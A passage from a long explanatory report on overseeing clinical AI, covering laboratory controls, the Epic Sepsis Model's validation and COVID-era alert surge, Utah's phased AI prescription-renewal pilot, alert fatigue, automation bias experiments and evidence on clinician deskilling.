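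Even the smaller shift therefore goes undetected for fewer than two and a half runs on average, which is usually less than a day if technologists run controls every eight hours. The X-ray hospital, which audits 200 released films a month, needs nearly three months to detect a fourfold rise in missed findings.

When a control fails, the laboratory stops releasing results for that test on that analyser, while other tests continue. Pending results stay in the queue while a technologist looks for the cause, which may be a spoiled reagent or a calibration that has drifted. The technologist fixes the fault, runs the controls again and retests the patients' samples. US regulations also require the laboratory to evaluate results back to the last acceptable run, since the fault may have begun at any time after it. Rechecking these results is much easier than rereading 1,800 X-rays, because the sample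 tubes are usually still in the refrigerator and the analyser can remeasure them in minutes.

The laboratory resumes releasing results when the controls pass. Staff can tell from the controls whether the repair worked, without waiting for patients to fall ill or arguing about whether a faint abnormality counts.

Controls can still miss errors that affect only patients' blood. In 2017, the FDA warned that biotin, a vitamin in many hair and nail supplements, could distort some laboratory tests, and it cited a patient who died after a falsely low result for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Ordinary controls would have passed because they contain no large dose of biotin. A mislabelled tube can also go undetected if the patient it came from and the patient named on it have similar results.

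Most diagnoses can't be checked against controls with known values, and the correct answer isn't available within minutes. The X-ray hospital could run 100 old films with known findings through its tool every morning. This would reveal a faulty software update within a day, but it would not have revealed the effect of the new detectors, because the old films were taken with the old detectors. An artificial chest X-rayed with the new detectors might show the change in contrast, but not whether the tool now misses collapsed lungs. For sepsis, a hospital can't create an artificial control patient.

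### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a model that calculated each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. If the score passed a threshold the hospital chose, the software could alert a nurse or doctor. It had no authority to treat anyone, so it was advisory on the five-level scale.

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the scores against records of 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in June 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model identified 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, so clinicians had to assess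 about eight patients for each one who had sepsis at some point.

That understates the burden if staff want to act in time. Wong and colleagues calculated that clinicians who reassessed patients at every high score would need 109 assessments to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. The alerts also added little to what doctors had already noticed, since only 183 of the 2,552 patients had a high score and had not received prompt antibiotics.

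The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the difference probably comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. But raising the threshold to reduce alerts would make the model miss more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed at a threshold of 6.

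Michigan had already switched the model off in April 2020, 14 months before this study was published. Alerts had increased suddenly after the arrival of COVID-19, which gave many patients fever and fast breathing without bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, attributes the decision to the hospital's committee for clinical AI and gives spurious alerts as the evidence. Singh also took part in the validation, so the letter is close to a first-hand account. It mentions no alert rate that the committee had agreed in advance to act on, and no test that the model would have to pass before being switched back on. As far as the published record shows, the hospital relied on people who recognized a problem and had the authority to respond.

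Other hospitals had the same surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Wong, Cao and colleagues, compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, although the number of inpatients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2). The researchers counted all alerts, not just false ones, and some patients with COVID-19 were dangerously ill, so the figures don't measure how far accuracy fell.

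A written rule could have detected the surge almost at once. The daily share of inpatients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. In a hospital with 520 inpatients, chance moves a 9% share by only about 1.3 percentage points from day to day, so a chart of the daily share would have raised an alarm within a day of a jump to 21%. A doctor would then have had to check a sample of the alerts, because the chart would look the same if twice as many patients really had sepsis.

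Such a chart would not have shown that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases throughout 2019, because nobody has a reason to complain when a patient has no alert. Researchers found the missed cases only by comparing the model's scores with diagnoses over ten months of admissions. A hospital that waits for complaints will tend to hear about software that interrupts staff too often, but seldom about software that fails to alert them when it should.

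Switching off an alert is also far easier than suspending a tool that releases cases. Michigan's clinicians were already responsible for every patient, so losing the alert's advice gave them no new work.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. Casey Ross of the health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. A locally trained model may differ from one hospital to the next, so each hospital needs its own validation.

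Later research suggests that that validation should check how well a model predicts sepsis before clinicians suspect it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the original model again at Michigan. The model looked accurate when scores from the entire stay were counted. Its AUC fell to 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were used, and it was close to chance when only scores from before clinicians began to suspect sepsis were used. Much of the apparent accuracy came from tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

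### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot is more like the X-ray tool, because the software is meant to act alone. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its rules during the pilot. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

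The attached list has 192 entries. They include contraceptives, inhalers, harmless items such as vitamin E, and common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

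A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If everything fits its guidelines, it prepares the renewal.

A case goes to a physician if the Surescripts record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if answers conflict, if there are signs of a complication, or if the case is too complex or outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. The case is then neither released nor deferred to a clinician, and a patient who has run out of heart medicine may go without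 it.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on these numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives 250 prescriptions per drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The signed agreement counts patients and requires review of every decision in phase two, so it is more gradual than Technology Networks' summary suggests.

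Phase two is the first in which a patient can collect the medicine before a physician has seen the decision. The pilot had not reached that phase by autumn 2026. Fierce Healthcare described it as still in phase one after seven months, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, stated in October that a physician still had to approve every renewal. All results so far therefore come from software that drafts decisions for a human to confirm.

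### What the state measures

Each month, Doctronic has to report how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of those a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the software agreed. It also reports complaints, a random sample of conversations, and any patient harm it learns of. The company runs its own automated checks, including an AI judge that reviews every conversation.

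The agreement names benchmarks for each phase, such as the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians, but it gives no number the software must reach. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises that phase two will start only after "consistent safety" in phase one, but it gives no figure either, so nobody outside the state government can tell whether 91% agreement is high enough.

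In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians also agreed with 69% of its decisions not to renew and considered the rest too cautious. At these rates, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first reviewing physician would want more information on about 65 of those, and would consider about 87 of the other 280 needlessly held back.

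A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 in our 1,000 requests that neither approved. This procedure can only raise the share judged appropriate, because no second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved, some of which might have been mistakes. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. If it had contained 250 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would run from about 87% to 95%.

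Agreement measures clinicians' reactions rather than confirmed outcomes. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, both the software and the reviewer would miss it, and the case would count as a success. The company's often-quoted 99.2% agreement on treatment plans is even weaker evidence about renewals, because it comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations.

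The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the Surescripts record with a full health record, which would also show blood tests, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. Officials concede that this information matters most in the care of long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. They still decided not to require access to the full record, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, they recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that it document the reason if a patient refuses.

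The argument rests partly on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory requirements for four drugs that were on the list: patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory values on file, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

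These proposals are the most specific deferral rules in the pilot's published documents. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. Officials proposed removing flecainide from the list of drugs. Undated slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that one drug has been removed and that the rules for certain others are clearer. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs have been removed.

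The safety evidence from Utah's pilot is reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its software and physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a physician had approved every prescription, the absence of known incidents can't show how the software would perform alone.

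### The dispute over suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, with 11 of its 14 members signing. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision about dose, side effects and whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. Its officials said a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That answer is reasonable for phase one but will no longer be available in phase two. The board is only advisory. Either the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations, the Office may first ask for a plan to correct the breach. Unlike the three-state rule, the pilot has no written step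 back, in its case from phase two to phase one, although the Office's director can amend the plan in writing.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. The state has since started an independent evaluation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the Stanford law and health policy scholar Michelle Mello, who worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did. There are already signs of pressure in that direction. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune the system to approve more requests and hoped to add drugs to the list. The agreement rates from phase one would not apply to a version that approved more requests.

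The monthly sample in phase three would detect such a change slowly. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 3% are inappropriate. A 5% sample would contain an average of 1.5 inappropriate renewals, or three if the rate doubled.

Utah has adjusted its approach in later pilots. Nolla Health's software, which has prescribed creams and gels for acne since October 2026, follows the same three stages with smaller numbers. HealthDay reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, review those for the next 400 patients weekly after they are sent, and then review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal system, August AI, which also screens patients for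 suicidal thoughts. According to HealthDay, August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

### The three precedents compared

| | Laboratory results | Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Distance of control samples from their known values | Increase in alerts, with no published chart | Agreement with physicians, approvals, escalations, complaints |
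| Threshold | Fixed in advance, such as one control beyond 3 SD | None published | None published |
| Action | Hold results for that test and recheck earlier ones | Turn off the alerts | Ask for a plan, amend the terms or end the pilot |
| Authority to act | Laboratory software and technologists | The hospital's committee for clinical AI | The state Office; Doctronic may also end the pilot |
| Route back to autonomy | Controls pass after the repair | Not applicable: the model only advised | No written test |

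Utah could use the laboratory's method more directly than an X-ray department can, because its software works from written answers. Each day, the state could send the system 50 invented patients, after physicians had agreed how each should be handled. One might take apixaban and mention dark stools, and another might have a newer prescription with a lower dose. If the system renewed either prescription, the state would know within minutes and could return every case to physicians until the fault was fixed. As with biotin in the laboratory, the test would miss any danger its designers had not thought to include, such as a real patient who doesn't mention the dark stools.

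## Clinicians' attention and what restricting autonomy does to it

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician reads every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. At the X-ray hospital, clinicians read every film during a suspension. Both safeguards depend on clinicians paying attention to what they check, and both take time they could spend on other patients. People who want to restrict clinical software and those who want to give it more freedom both say they are protecting clinicians' attention.

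### The case for restriction

Every alert asks a clinician for a judgement, even if the alert turns out to be wrong. When a condition is rare, most alerts are wrong. Suppose software watches 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the condition, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

true alerts: 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alerts: 9,900 × 0.10 = 990

Only 7.5% of the 1,070 alerts are correct. If each alert takes two minutes, clinicians spend almost 36 hours on them, including 33 hours on patients who don't have the condition. The Epic Sepsis Model did slightly better, since about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

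Clinicians learn to dismiss alerts when most of them need no action, a decline in response called *alert fatigue*. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, meaning that they dismissed the warning and carried on. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, so many were sensible, but doctors were also dismissing many warnings that deserved a response.

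The number of alerts also seems to matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit.

Software that gives fewer alerts can therefore help more patients, even if it misses more cases. Suppose clinicians receive 1,070 alerts, of which 80 are true, and act on 60% of the true ones, helping 48 patients. A stricter threshold might lower sensitivity to 65% and raise specificity to 97%, giving 65 true alerts and 297 false ones. If clinicians then act on 90% of the true alerts, they help 58 patients. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own before relying on this argument.

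Drafts cause the opposite problem, because they are usually right. If the X-ray tool drafted "normal" reports for the 4,000 films it now releases, a radiologist who signed all of them without looking would be right 399 times out of 400. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when software rarely makes mistakes, and that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias more likely. On this view, clinicians should do the important reading themselves, so that they form an opinion before seeing the software's output and stay in practice in case the software fails.

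### The case against reviewing every output

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who rejects it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. A false alert can therefore be a far greater burden than the two minutes in the calculation above.

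The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. If they can't, the review mainly moves responsibility from the developer to the clinician.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from an electronic component. In their project, clinicians held mock consultations with actors playing patients, while a simulated AI tool gave information or advice. The clinicians and the actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Their agreement shows what people expect, which may differ from what a court would decide.

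Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also consider clinicians' vigilance too unreliable to guarantee safety, and suggest designs to support it. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. Jia and colleagues, whose criteria for delegation were described earlier, go further and let software decide suitable cases alone, partly to reduce the time clinicians spend on review.

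Human review can also worsen the results of good software. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites tests of complex medical reasoning in which AI systems alone did better than people with access to the same systems, though it notes that such tests cover only part of clinical practice.

### Restricting decisions and restricting interruptions

People in this dispute often confuse two restrictions. A hospital can restrict what software may decide, for example by withdrawing its authority to release films. It can also restrict when software may interrupt clinicians, for example by letting it flag only films with very high scores. Suppose the X-ray tool would flag 2,000 films a month under a loose limit and 300 under a strict one.

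| | Loose limit on flags | Strict limit on flags |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may not release films | 10,000 readings, 2,000 interruptions | 10,000 readings, 300 interruptions |
| The tool may release 4,000 films | 6,000 readings, 2,000 interruptions | 6,000 readings, 300 interruptions |

The hospital can choose any of the four combinations. Withdrawing release adds 4,000 readings and does not change the flags. The strict limit removes 1,700 interruptions but no readings.

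The number of false alerts is a good reason to limit interruptions, but not to withdraw the software's permission to release reports, since that gives clinicians more to judge. Automation bias is a reason to have clinicians read films without a draft, though this takes the most time. It doesn't support letting software draft reports but not release them, because that rule produces thousands of drafts that are nearly always right.

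The objections to universal review, however, concern decisions, so they don't count against a strict limit on interruptions, which would spare the endocrinologist some of these dilemmas. But weak review alone doesn't justify releasing drafts unreviewed, because a radiologist who catches only half of the errors still catches some that would otherwise go out. Skipping review is better only if the errors it would have caught matter less than the time it would have taken, so the hospital needs to know how many errors clinicians catch.

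There is less disagreement about interruptions. In their editorial *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, Price and Von Raesfeld argue that alerts now arrive within minutes but the response can take weeks, so earlier detection only gives patients longer to worry. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed mock-ups of alerts to 11 emergency and intensive-care clinicians, and ten preferred an opt-in design. The two versions also differed in wording, which may partly explain the preference. In a survey of 57 clinicians at the same health system, 75% would trust AI advice about a stable patient but only 44% about a critically ill one. Opt-in alerts suit stable patients better regardless of trust, because a busy clinician may not open an alert about someone who is deteriorating.

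### How well people check software

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one of the clearest experiments on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

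| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group lost almost half of its accuracy. The effect may be larger or smaller in practice, because a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, and radiologists normally have a patient's earlier images and history.

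*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when software gets worse. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They had read that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the image on the screen also didn't belong to the sound.

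Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the first block, participants using the AI were also less accurate than the AI alone (81% against 90%), which supports the complaint that human review can replace correct answers with wrong ones.

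Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, but this popular remedy for automation bias did not help. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so they were replacing their own correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues warn against generalizing too far, because the AI's performance declined much more steeply than in most drift and the participants had no patient in front of them.

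Language models cause similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians to work through six written cases with either correct ChatGPT advice or advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Although all the physicians had taken a course on using AI, those given the flawed advice averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

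A second trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, three of which contained errors. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light helps only when the other models detect the error. In the Stanford experiment on brain scans, all six programs gave the same wrong answer 138 times, and a green light on such a case would probably make a doctor less careful.

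The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its level without advice. It adds that people defer more when an output is hard to verify, and that showing the software's reasons doesn't consistently help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

Some evidence from real consultations points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which an intake chatbot helped some physicians. The researchers could do no better than chance at telling those physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying its assessments. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught them.

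These results are relevant to the X-ray hospital's choice between releasing 4,000 films and sending them to radiologists as drafts. The table below uses the mammography rates for wrong suggestions and the earlier assumption that clinicians miss 10% of findings when they read without a draft.

| How clinicians check the 4,000 films | Findings caught in a normal month (of 10) | After the new detectors (of 40) |
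|---|---|---|
| Reading without a draft | 9 | 36 |
| Very experienced radiologists checking drafts | 5 | 18 |
| Inexperienced radiologists checking drafts | 2 | 8 |

If one missed finding is as bad as 200 readings, 4,000 readings are worthwhile only if they catch at least 20 findings. Reading without a draft meets that threshold after the change of detectors but not in a normal month. Checking drafts doesn't meet it in either case. However, if checking a draft takes half as long as reading a film, the very experienced radiologists would meet it after the change. The comparison is rough, because rating a mammogram on a scale is a different task from spotting a collapsed lung.

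The calculation also leaves out what the hospital learns. Very experienced radiologists would find 18 errors a month in the drafts instead of five, a difference much easier to notice than two missed findings in an audit of 200 films. Poor review can give an early warning even when it protects few of the patients concerned.

### What release does to the remaining work

When the tool releases 4,000 films, radiologists have fewer films to read, and the share with a finding rises from 10% to 16.5%.

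People are more likely to overlook things that are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half of the images, and 30% when one appeared in 1% of them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half of the mammograms showed one, and 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work.

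A rise from 10% to 16.5% is far smaller. In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003), Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on readers' AUC. However, AUC could stay the same even if readers became more willing to call a film abnormal. Release may make radiologists slightly more alert, but a hospital shouldn't rely on this effect.

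The rarity of findings matters more when a suspension returns films to clinicians. After the change of detectors, only 1% of the 4,000 films that the tool would have released show a finding. If the hospital gives these films to a separate team, that team will be searching for rare findings in a long series of normal films, much like the volunteers who missed 30%. The hospital should mix these films with the other 6,000 so that one film in ten again shows a finding. This also makes the return test more reliable.

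Release can make a working day more tiring. Assume again that the films the tool releases take half as long to read as the others. A list of 100 mixed films then takes as long as 80 of the harder ones, so if the department still expects radiologists to read 100 films a day, the workload rises by 25%. Each radiologist also has 16 or 17 findings to report instead of ten. The hospital should therefore set daily lists by expected reading time. Savings like the 44% reduction in mammogram reading in the MASAI trial should also be judged by reading time, because the figure is based on the number of readings, not hours.

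A trainee who reads 50 films a day sees about eight findings instead of five, which is useful practice. But the tool removes the films that look most clearly normal, which staff must recognize quickly and confidently during a suspension. The hospital could have trainees read some released films without knowing what the tool decided, and have a senior radiologist check their answers.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

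Most of the direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera. AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Researchers usually measure the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 with the three months after (HMP Global Learning Network, *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*). Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after (The ASCO Post, *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*). These counts give a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5.

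Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and busier doctors may find less. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, which fits his explanation but also fits a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues call the work hypothesis-generating.

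Their critics disagree about what the fall would mean if it is real. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, distinguish automation bias, an immediate error of judgement, from "skill reallocation", in which doctors gradually practise less of what the software does well and attend to other things. They consider this harmful only if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in the same exchange of letters, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their gaze less and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps, which suggests the doctors were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching.

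Newer studies have not reproduced the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

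| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases. But the trial is too small to settle whether the doctors' performance changed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so it doesn't rule out a fall of five points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

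Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, observed one Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had found many adenomas at the start improved. Only half of the examination rooms had AI, so if doctors moved between rooms, they kept practising without it, which may have protected their skill.

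Adenoma counts may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study matched patients but did not randomize them, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. In a randomized trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra adenomas found with AI were also mostly tiny, but doctors found advanced ones about equally often with and without it. The trial supports the suspicion that AI adds mainly small findings, but not the claim that it makes doctors miss dangerous ones.

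Adenoma detection tends to rise while AI is running. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, where detection improved among doctors of every skill level at the facilities with AI. These results don't show what happens to detection when the AI is switched off.

None of these studies tested release. A colonoscopist with AI still performs the whole examination but may search less carefully. Radiologists at the X-ray hospital, by contrast, stop seeing 4,000 films and can read the other 6,000 without the tool's help. These radiologists would probably keep their skill at finding disease but lose some practice with the easiest normal films. The quarterly rehearsal described earlier would restore a little of that practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such periods without AI and want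 hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without it separately.

### Measuring whether review is real

A signature shows that a clinician approved an output, but not that they examined it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what reviewers need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Reviewers can have all of this and still be careless, so a hospital also has to measure what they do.

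Time is the easiest measure of attention, because the software can record when a clinician opens and signs each draft. If radiologists usually take 40 seconds to read a normal film but sign most drafts in four, they can't be reading those films properly. A longer time doesn't prove that they are, since a film may be open while the radiologist answers the telephone. The hospital should count implausibly fast approvals, because an average hides them.

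The override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject or change, means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose a blinded audit finds errors in 1% of drafts, but clinicians change only 0.2%. Even if every change corrects an error, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. A high rate does not prove careful review either, because doctors who dismiss 90% of drug alerts may be doing so by reflex.

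Changes in the override rate can reveal a fault that clinicians don't consciously notice. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was always wrong and participants were right 58% of the time, so they must have disagreed with it on 58% of recordings. In the first block, the AI was right on 90% of recordings and participants on 81%, so they must have disagreed with it on between 9% and 29%. The disagreement rate therefore at least doubled, yet seven out of eight participants didn't mention a problem until someone asked. A hospital that tracked disagreements across all its clinicians could have alerted them to the fault.

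The most direct way to test whether clinicians check automated drafts is to plant errors in them. A hospital can take an old film with a known finding, attach a draft report marked "normal", and put it on a radiologist's list. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In one test that used AI-drafted messages to patients, 75% of physicians missed the planted error, according to Raj Ratwani, a patient-safety researcher quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

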